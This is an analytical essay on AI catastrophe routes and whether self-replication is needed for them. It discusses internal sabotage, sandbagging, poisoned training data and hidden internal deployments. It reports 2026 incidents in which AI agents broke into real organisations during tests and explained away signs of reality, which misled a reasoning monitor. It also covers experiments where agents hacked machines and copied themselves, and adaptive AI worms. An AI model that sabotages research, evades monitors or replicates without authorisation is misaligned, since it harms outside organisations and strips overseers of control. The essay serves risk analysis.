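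An AI could conceivably cause a catastrophe without copying itself. Suppose an internal model falsifies the tests on its successor. The developer trusts the tests, releases the successor and sells it to organisations that put it in charge of dangerous things. The successor then does great harm in the course of approved use. A careful developer could prevent this at several points, for instance by repeating the tests with different tools or having outsiders repeat them. But no step is absurd, which is enough to show that self-replication isn't strictly necessary for a catastrophe.

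Anthropic's overall estimate of this kind of risk rose during 2026. In February it called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its broad estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. The August assessment covers the period ending 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

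These ratings are a company's assessment of itself, given in words without supporting numbers. The change is also only weak evidence about internal sabotage in particular, because the broad estimate covers escape as well as sabotage, and the incidents Anthropic cited were attacks on outside organisations during tests.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the platform's live systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which should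 have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had all been trying to solve hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

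- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Along the way it tried to obtain money and failed.
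- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The immediate cause was human error. A misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the models with internet access, although they had been told in their instructions that they had none. Anthropic first considered the events closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It later withdrew that view and blamed biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

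The evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model pieces of what it had seen during the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

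Two further cases came to light in August. Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, also during a test. A wider search through roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic also acknowledges an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

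Whether any of the models copied themselves matters more here than how much damage they did. In July Anthropic said that in none of its three incidents did Claude "exfiltrate itself" or deliberately try to escape its test environment. That statement covers theft of the weights but not copying. In its later assessment, Anthropic says that every incident involved a single instance working alone, which rules out a running copy. The Hugging Face case is less certain. Anthropic's denial doesn't cover OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic's short account of their attack doesn't mention copying. Well over a thousand agents were involved, so one would want a clear statement that none of them had started others without permission before counting the attack as harm without replication.

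None of these events was a catastrophe. Anthropic reported stolen credentials, exposed data, some deleted records and a malicious package that the library removed within the hour. Anthropic could also end the danger by stopping the runs, and it halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first noticed the suspicious transcripts. The incidents show only that models can take serious unauthorised action against outside organisations without copying themselves.

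These incidents are also not good examples of the internal danger that Stix and Clymer describe. The models were taking tests, without some of the safeguards that released versions have, on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. No model was corrupting research or training. Anthropic found no goal in any of its incidents beyond finishing the assigned task, whereas a scheming system would have had aims of its own.

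We can, however, learn quite a lot from these incidents about the quality of monitoring. The earliest cases in Anthropic's July announcement dated from April, but the company discovered them only in late July, after another company's accident prompted it to look. The January case was not discovered until August. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. When Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because its reasoning persuaded the monitor that the whole environment was simulated. A scheming model would have stronger reasons to write persuasive explanations.

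### Whether the argument brings replication back in

Defenders of the red line can object that the argument about internal systems still depends on copying. A single instance could hardly slow down a whole company's safety research. The danger comes from thousands of copies doing much of the work at once.

The objection is right about the numbers. Sandbagging in particular requires frequent bad work in many different places. But running many instances with the developer's approval is not self-replication, and a rule against self-replication would not apply to them. The objection shows that a large population of misaligned copies is dangerous whoever made it, so the red line's defenders have reason to care about a system that could produce such a population on its own. It doesn't show that self-replication is necessary, because developers already produce large populations on purpose.

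Unapproved instances are a harder case. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents might use their developer's computing power for an "unauthorized internal deployment", for example by diverting capacity meant for experiments to research on defeating monitors. Anthropic distinguishes a model that starts a complete instance of itself on a separate set of chips from one that only sets up a program with privileged access to instances already running.

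A complete instance is self-replication but not self-exfiltration, since the weights have stayed inside the company. It is less obvious whether it also runs beyond the reach of the model's principals, and so counts as *uncontrolled* replication, because the copy sits on the developer's own machines and staff could switch it off once they knew about it. It is sensible to count it for as long as it stays hidden, since people cannot switch off something they don't know is running. A copy that staff notice within the hour never gets beyond their reach. Anthropic draws a similar line by duration and treats unapproved deployments that last less than a few days as ordinary sabotage.

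The privileged program, like an agent's subagents, does not count as self-copying, because it only uses instances that are already running. It could do just as much harm as a complete instance, since both let a model work without the usual monitoring, but only the complete instance would break a rule against self-copying.

The critics therefore have to drop one of their examples, or at least half of it. The table lists Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe, with its February ratings of how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest acts would be. The last column applies the definitions above and is not Anthropic's.

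| Route | How often | How difficult | Does it need self-copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | High | Low | No |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | No |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later models to use | Low | High | No |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Low | High | Yes |
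| Lasting unapproved deployment inside the developer | Moderate | High | Only if the model starts a complete instance |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | No |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | No |

Six of the eight routes need no self-copying, but that doesn't mean they make up three-quarters of the risk. The last two rows cover approved use by other organisations.

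The routes may still depend on one another, because a copy that nobody was monitoring would be the ideal place for a model to plan other sabotage. Clymer and colleagues list contaminating training data and researching exfiltration among the things such a copy might do. If serious sabotage usually required a hidden copy, most of the internal risk would involve replication too. How often it does depends on the kind of sabotage. A model can do poor work within its ordinary assignments without a separate place to plan, but poisoning a successor's training data without detection might take preparation that a hidden copy would make easier.

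Security that stops weights from leaving a developer's systems does nothing about a hidden copy already running inside them. To catch such copies, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers have tools to detect large unauthorised uses of computing power. Anthropic listed this kind of monitoring among its protections in February and rated it weak for the purpose, but added that its chips are valuable enough that many staff would notice if something else were using them.

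A model that plants its goals in its successor has not copied itself by any of the definitions, because the successor would have different weights and abilities and people would have ordered its training. Somebody might still say that the model has reproduced in the sense that matters. The Beijing scientists' red line comes closer to covering this case, because it extends to systems that create or improve other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Here the developer would have approved the training without knowing what was in the data. Clymer and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as "meaningful" human approval, and they recommend that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems even when AI does most of the work. If approval given in ignorance doesn't count, the Beijing statement would forbid this kind of sabotage, but under its clause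 on improvement.

Replication might also result from a loss of control. A misaligned model that had gained control of its developer would have good reasons to copy itself to other machines, if only to make itself harder to remove. Catastrophes that began with sabotage would then involve uncontrolled replication too, which would make replication look almost necessary for catastrophe even though it came after the loss of control. By then, the people responsible for enforcing a ban on replication would no longer be able to do so.

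## Danger from approved mass use and from persuading the people in charge

Once a developer releases a model, companies, government departments and private users run as many instances as they will pay for. If this approved use led to a catastrophe, no system would have needed to escape or copy itself, because people would have made all the copies. A system might also get its way by persuading its principals. And a system with no harmful aims of its own could do great damage by obeying a principal who wants to seize power.

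### Two stories about useful systems

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two failure scenarios in which people deploy AI throughout the economy because it is useful. He rejects the familiar picture of a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise.

The slower story is about measurement. Machine learning improves a system by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is much easier to measure whether a system has persuaded a voter than whether it has helped the voter work out which candidate is better. Christiano expects companies to use AI to raise profits, police forces to use it to reduce complaints, and legislators to use it to look as though they are solving problems. At first these measures roughly match what people want. Later they stop matching,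 and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct the measures for a while, until the arrangement becomes too complicated for human reasoning and the job of correcting it also goes to systems trained on some measure. People lose control gradually, and there may never be a moment at which everyone agrees that they have lost it.

The other story adds systems that seek influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving, and a system that wanted influence would score well, because scoring well is a good way to get it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. At first they would be useful and look harmless. They would stop cooperating once society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. He thinks this would probably happen during a war,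 a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen without violence, for example if military leaders issued an order and their automated forces ignored it.

Neither story requires a system to copy itself. Companies and governments install the copies, and the influence-seeking systems benefit from this spread. Self-copying might matter later, since Christiano thinks people probably couldn't get rid of these systems, and a system that can start itself elsewhere is harder to remove. But he also expects many people to sympathise with AI systems, and sympathisers could keep them running just as well.

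Anthropic's experiment, in which training on badly scored tasks made a model misbehave, gives some evidence for the mechanism in the slower story. However, the experiment involved only one model, and its developer was looking for the problem. The claim that bad measures could steer a whole society rests on argument, and Christiano himself writes that any precise vision of the catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

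### A population of copies as large as humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who was director of AI strategy at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat people by their numbers, without being cleverer. He thinks all of civilisation would be in trouble if AI systems with roughly human skills set out to take power from humanity and were about as numerous as people.

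A population of that size is more plausible than it sounds, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run many copies. According to *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, the essay assumes that somebody develops human-level AI by 2036 and that it is useful in a broad range of jobs and spreads quickly. Under those assumptions, hundreds of millions of new AI workers could appear within about a year.

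On this account, people make the copies, at least at first, and lose control when the copies turn against them together. Karnofsky's summary on his blog, Cold Takes, lists several things that advanced AI could do, such as manipulating people, and marks "quickly copying itself" as the crucial one. That wording suggests self-replication, but the argument depends only on there being a large number of copies, even if a cloud company started every one of them on a customer's order.

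The critic, who claims no special expertise, doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers so quickly, or that these workers would be much use outside sectors that employ a lot of knowledge workers. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible and thinks the huge numbers are not critical to that conclusion. If so, Karnofsky's argument may need fewer copies than he supposes, which makes self-copying matter even less to it.

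Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* suggests why the number of AI copies could matter even if they never act together. He agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system when there are fewer systems and more human work goes into each deployment. He also said that removing almost any single factor he discussed would still leave some risk, so he does not seem to regard large numbers as necessary.

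The number of copies may therefore matter much more than whether the system made them itself. A rule against self-replication would leave a hundred million approved instances running. A rule that limited how many instances could do a certain kind of work, or made a named person responsible for each group of them, would be relevant to the danger Karnofsky describes, whoever had started the instances. Defenders of the red line can still argue that self-made copies are more dangerous than the same number of approved instances, because an approved instance has an owner who can stop paying for it, whereas nobody may be able to switch off a copy that the system made for itself.

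### Firms that copy agents for profit

In the 2024 online discussion in which Ngo called ARA overrated, another participant argued that a non-autonomous version would come first. If an agent can earn enough to pay for its own computing power, it can probably earn more than that, and a human owner can keep the difference. In the participant's scenario, someone starts a company that sells an agent's services and uses the income to rent more computing power. The company lets the agent learn from its growing records in whatever way increases profit. Because setting up servers is a nuisance, the company also lets the agent rent some itself and start new instances of itself on them. The owner can still shut down any instance that malfunctions.

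One of the participant's two conclusions about rogue agents was that competition between such companies would push down the price of AI services, or push up the price of computing power, until the two were equal and an independent agent could no longer support itself. This standard argument about competitive markets is sound, but it does not cover an agent that steals its computing power.

The other conclusion is that these companies are less alarming than rogue agents in one respect, because their agents remain under the legal authority of managers, whom a misaligned agent would have to bribe, persuade or blackmail before it could gain much power. But they are also more alarming, because there is no red line at which to stop them. Companies already sell agents, rent servers automatically and train models on commercial data, and nobody treats any of these steps as forbidden.

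The claim about red lines is right about some of the texts but not others. The examples from the Global Call and the World Economic Forum concern copying without authorisation, so they don't cover an agent whose owner has told it to start instances as demand grows. The Beijing statement requires human assistance as well as authorisation, so an agent that rents a server and starts a working copy of itself could cross that line during routine maintenance. Governments might not want to enforce the line against a profitable and otherwise harmless company, but an exception for such companies would cover the case that worried the participant most.

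### Gradual disempowerment

An owner who could stop an instance may have strong reasons not to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base a theory of catastrophe on such reasons in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content.

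If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. Wages would fall as a share of income, so people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would get their revenue from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

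Copying is central to this account because it helps explain why AI would displace people so fast. A human expert takes years to train and can't be duplicated, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Ordinary firms and ministries therefore make the copies as they compete with one another. This requires no scheming by the AI systems, each of which may be doing just what its owner asked.

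The paper distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than today but can no longer steer the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot reliably obtain food, land or energy because AI-run industries outbid them. Absolute disempowerment is clearly a catastrophe. Relative disempowerment is also one if it lasts, because people lose control over the future, though some might live through it without thinking a disaster had happened.

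*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which AI takes over paid work and people cannot afford what they need to survive. It attributes the harm to many systems embedded in society rather than to a single agent or event. Much of the protection would then have to come "downstream", from how governments manage the spread of AI and support people who lose their incomes. Those governments would learn very little from a test of whether one model can copy itself.

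A quantitative model on the blog of the AI research group EleutherAI covers a narrower kind of drift, in the AI labour used to build later AI. It divides that labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool, each of which tends to make later systems behave as it does. The cooperative pool also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which the group calls leakage, while monitoring and repair counteract this. With the group's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25 per cent of the total. The group treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. If leakage were half as large as estimated, the share would settle just under 10 per cent.

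The outcome in this model does not depend on a single moment when people hand over control. Autonomous replication is only one of several ways bad behaviour could spread, along with poisoned training data and traits passed from one generation of models to the next. But the results rest on rough estimates and on the assumption, which the group says is untrue today, that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. If only a fraction of it does, the pool of uncooperative systems stays small.

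### Whether people would withdraw approved systems

An approved system has known owners who can withdraw it, which is an advantage over an escaped copy. Christiano and Kulveit's group both argue that withdrawal becomes harder as society comes to depend on AI. Christiano thinks some states might slow down but would then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit's group makes the same point about companies.

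That answer is strongest once people already depend heavily on AI, and much weaker in the early years, when a company or ministry could still go back to its old way of working. People could use those years to keep trained staff and to practise running important services without AI. Christiano thinks people would need a deliberate, large-scale effort of this sort to withstand a sudden failure of automated systems, and that it might be very expensive.

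Approved systems also get more scrutiny than a copy hidden on a stolen server, because customers complain, journalists investigate, rivals look for faults and courts can demand documents. Christiano replies that watching only works as long as the watchers understand more than the systems they watch, and that once people have to rely on automated monitors, the monitors may develop the same faults as those systems. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take drastic action. The EleutherAI model gives some support to each side. In it, observed misbehaviour generally rises with actual misbehaviour, so people get warnings, but for every safe course of development there is an unsafe one that looks almost the same.

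Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He argues that in Kulveit's paper and a similar one, feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest movements and counter-movements, countries that adopt AI at very different speeds, and people who resent it as well as people who grow attached to it. Any of these could divert or reverse a trend.

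This is a fair criticism of how confident such scenarios can sound, but Kulveit's group does consider resistance. The group argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that fixing a problem in one area can cause harm in another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and shares them out, its citizens get an income but now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The paper explains how resistance might fail but does not show that it usually would. Jedlička does not conclude that the danger is small. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, before any system is powerful enough to take control.

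There is good evidence that people copy useful systems in large numbers, and the incentives to keep doing so are strong. People still disagree about whether this ends in a lasting loss of control. Rulers in the closest historical parallels, such as the rentier states, still needed a human army.

### Persuasion

A misaligned system under human authority could try to persuade the people in charge of it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested the idea that people could safely keep a powerful AI sealed off from the world and talk to it by text. He played the AI, and another person played the gatekeeper, who could decide to let it out. He reported that he persuaded his first two gatekeepers to do so. Because he kept the conversations secret, the games were few and a human played the AI, the experiment shows little more than that some people give in when they expected not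 to.

Researchers have since measured how persuasive real systems are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A large study found that filling messages with facts mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual, although another study found that tailoring helped considerably.

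The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published in June by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic.

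The researchers tested the AI against ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

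| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in these groups had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for the charity Save the Children.

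The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A rule that made an AI adviser's replies slower and shorter might therefore remove much of its advantage in conversation, but it would be hard to apply to an adviser whose job is to write long briefings.

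The study is strong evidence about AI's ability to persuade in one setting, but that setting differs from a minister's office or a boardroom. The researchers told the AI to persuade, so they did not test whether a system would try to do so unasked. The participants gave an opinion or a donation and did not have to answer for a decision afterwards. An executive who decides whether to give an AI system more authority has colleagues, lawyers and competitors who may disagree, and usually has days or months to think. Officials also tend to know their subject. The AI still had a clear lead over human persuaders among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand, but it was smaller, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed.

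Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that misaligned systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them, but their reported experiments did not test this. To control an institution, a system would have to do more than shift answers to a survey question by about 14 points. It would have to win over several people with different interests, on matters they care about, and keep them persuaded after the consequences became visible.

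An AI adviser with enough influence over what people know could affect a decision without arguing for it. Kulveit's group expects politicians to turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Christiano imagines investors surrounded by automated advisers that manipulate them into believing their money has achieved something. Having many copies would help, since the same model could advise a regulator, the company it regulates and the newspapers that report on both, and every copy would be approved. Anthropic listed a similar danger, sabotage of decisions in major governments, among its eight routes to catastrophe. Nobody has yet shown a deployed system sabotaging decisions in this way.

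### A system that obeys a ruler

A system could also help cause a lasting disaster by obeying one of its principals. Kulveit's group illustrates this with the police and the armed forces. Every government, however brutal, has needed people to carry out its orders. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse to obey. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and a government that could predict unrest and stop it early would have less to fear from protest. Rulers would find automated forces attractive because AI systems that their owners fully control do not build up independent power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

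*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about this danger. It warns about AI workforces loyal only to the head of an institution, systems that somebody has given secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful systems. The person seizing power can run as many instances as the available hardware allows and has strong reasons to keep them under control, so self-replication adds nothing.

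It is debatable whether the result would be an AI catastrophe in the sense used so far, because a handful of people would still control the future. If "human control" means control by people in general, a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be such a catastrophe, and it could also count as existential harm in Grey and Segerie's sense. Someone who mainly fears that AI systems will pursue their own aims may prefer to call it an old political danger brought about with new tools.

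People have often tried to seize power, and soldiers who refused to shoot have sometimes stopped them. The new claim is that AI could replace enough soldiers and officials to remove this check. No ruler has yet done this. Software can watch a population and plan an operation, but holding a capital city also takes people or machines on the streets. Rivals might have AI systems of their own. Developers could also train their models to refuse to take part, but that protection would disappear if the would-be ruler controlled the developer.

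A rule against unauthorised copying would be of little use in such a case, because the president or chief executive who ordered the copies could claim to have authorised them.

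## What experiments on self-copying have shown

The other half of the critics' case is about whether copies that nobody in charge ordered would be much of a threat. Most of the evidence on AI systems' ability to copy themselves comes from laboratories. In all the experiments below, the researchers set up the situation and kept the copies on machines they controlled, so none of them is a case of uncontrolled replication.

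How well these results apply to an escaped system depends partly on what the researchers did. If they told the system to copy itself, the result shows that it can do so but not that it is inclined to. If they gave it access to the second machine, or planted the weakness that let it in, the system may find real machines much harder to enter. It also matters whether the system copied itself or installed some other model, because a strong system that installs a weak one has not produced a second strong system.

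### Copying onto a machine that the researchers provided

Until late 2024, testers mostly had AI systems attempt separate parts of self-replication. METR, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested whether an agent could get a language model running on another machine, but Pan and colleagues point out that the model was never the agent's own. METR used GPT-J and the two companies used Mistral-7B, both small models that anyone can download.

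In December 2024 Pan and colleagues reported what they believed were the first complete cases of AI self-replication. They built agents on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They told each agent ten times to create a running copy of itself on the machine it was already using. The Llama agent succeeded five times and the Qwen agent nine times, and neither refused. The Llama agent did not know how to replicate in three of its trials. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own language model while trying to clear an obstacle.

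The copy was separate in that it would survive if someone stopped the original program, but unplugging the machine would have stopped both. The group had first copied a system between two computers on a local network, then moved the repeated trials to a single isolated machine for safety. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critical commentary, calls the work a "rather crude attempt" with few trials, though it accepts that relatively weak models succeeded. Ten trials leave plenty of room for luck. An agent with a true success rate of one half would succeed three or fewer times, or seven or more, in about a third of such ten-trial experiments.

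The March 2025 follow-up was broader and somewhat harder, and 11 of 32 systems succeeded. Each agent had to use login details from the researchers to request a new container, a closed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The researchers had also left out some of the software the agent would need. The best agents, built on Mistral-Large and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, succeeded in seven out of ten trials. For the smallest successful model, with about 14 billion weights, the paper gives a success rate of 10 per cent in one place and 30 per cent in another. Models with greater general ability tended to do better, and no agent succeeded if its model scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a public test of reasoning, coding and other skills. When the researchers made the container harder to use, an agent built on Qwen2.5 deleted existing files to make room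 for itself.

These experiments show that freely available models from 2024 could copy themselves when asked and given access. The results made the companies' earlier reassurances about their own, generally stronger models outdated, but the experiments did not test whether a model could find a machine and keep control of it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered more of that work in 2025, but as separate tasks. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models on 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a copy, and keeping it running for a long time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds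 in only 7 per cent of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

AISI used simulated versions of payment processors and other outside services where it could. According to AISI, a model that fails the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes them all may still fail when it has to do them in sequence.

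### Breaking in first

The Fudan agents had permission to use the second machine, but Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, required theirs to break in. They published the results of more than 1,000 runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). A single prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and leave a complete working copy of a model and its scaffolding there. The researchers wrote the target applications themselves, each with one easy weakness and no defences. They also left the machine's login details inside, where real applications rarely keep them.

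The table gives the results for the first target. A run counts as a success if the newly installed model answers questions. The success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Released | Runs without refusal | Successes | Rate | Weights it installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% | Qwen's |
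| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | – | 47 | 9 | 19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | – | 48 | 16 | 33% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | – | 31 | 4 | 13% | Its own |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | – | 25 | 0 | 0% | Its own |

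The success rate of Anthropic's models at copying themselves rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Nearly all the improvement was in installing the copy. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but moved the weights across in only eight, while Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36. Because the targets were so easy to enter, the experiment can't show whether Claude also became better at breaking into well-defended machines.

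Leaving out refusals makes sense if the aim is to measure ability, but it changes some of the figures a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate over all 82 was 15 per cent.

Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. They demonstrated a single successful chain, in which the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, prompted once, broke into three machines in turn, on three continents, and left a working copy of itself on each. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. In a separate series with the 122-billion-weight model, 19 per cent of agents succeeded on the first target. Agents starting from a machine that an earlier agent had set up succeeded in 9 per cent of runs on the second target and 6 per cent on the third.

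Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told *The Guardian* that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected the results to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely accept the point about their targets. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, weakly protected and have the specialised processors that large models need.

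### Spreading through a network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a system could spread when it could choose among many targets. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks exploit. The experimental worm used a freely available language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered.

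Researchers released a self-copying AI system 15 times into a simulated company network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines. In two runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted weakness, could be reached from every other, and had no defensive software. Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take control succeeded, but the copies kept trying until they controlled most of the machines. The agent made constant mistakes when it had to install itself unaided, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools. With these, it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it controlled, though the language model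 still had to handle whatever the tools couldn't.

The researchers left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal version might be harder to detect. The agent sometimes rewrote its own program after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself, so later copies were not always identical to the first.

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told *Scientific American* that the study was a "wake-up call" and that researchers should develop countermeasures as fast as possible. Lie did not take part in the study, though Guan and colleagues thank him for his feedback. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses had arrived. The 61.8 per cent figure does not support a claim that strong, because in those runs the worm's language model ran on the researchers'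 own processors.

### Household devices

All these copies needed powerful machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, examined whether a model could instead spread across cheap devices in people's homes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, they predict that small models may be only months away from doing so on products such as television boxes and smart ovens. Their evidence comes from several separate tests, none of which covered the whole process under realistic conditions.

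In one test, researchers checked whether such devices can run a useful model at all. DT Next's *Anthropic warns small AI models could soon replicate across smart devices*, which summarises a report in *Fortune*, says they divided Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, among 15 television boxes costing about 55 dollars each. The model worked but was extremely slow. Finance.ua's *ШІ-моделі можуть навчитися самостійно поширюватися через телевізори та розумні пристрої* gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word or part of a word every two and a half seconds. People installed the model, so this did not test self-copying.

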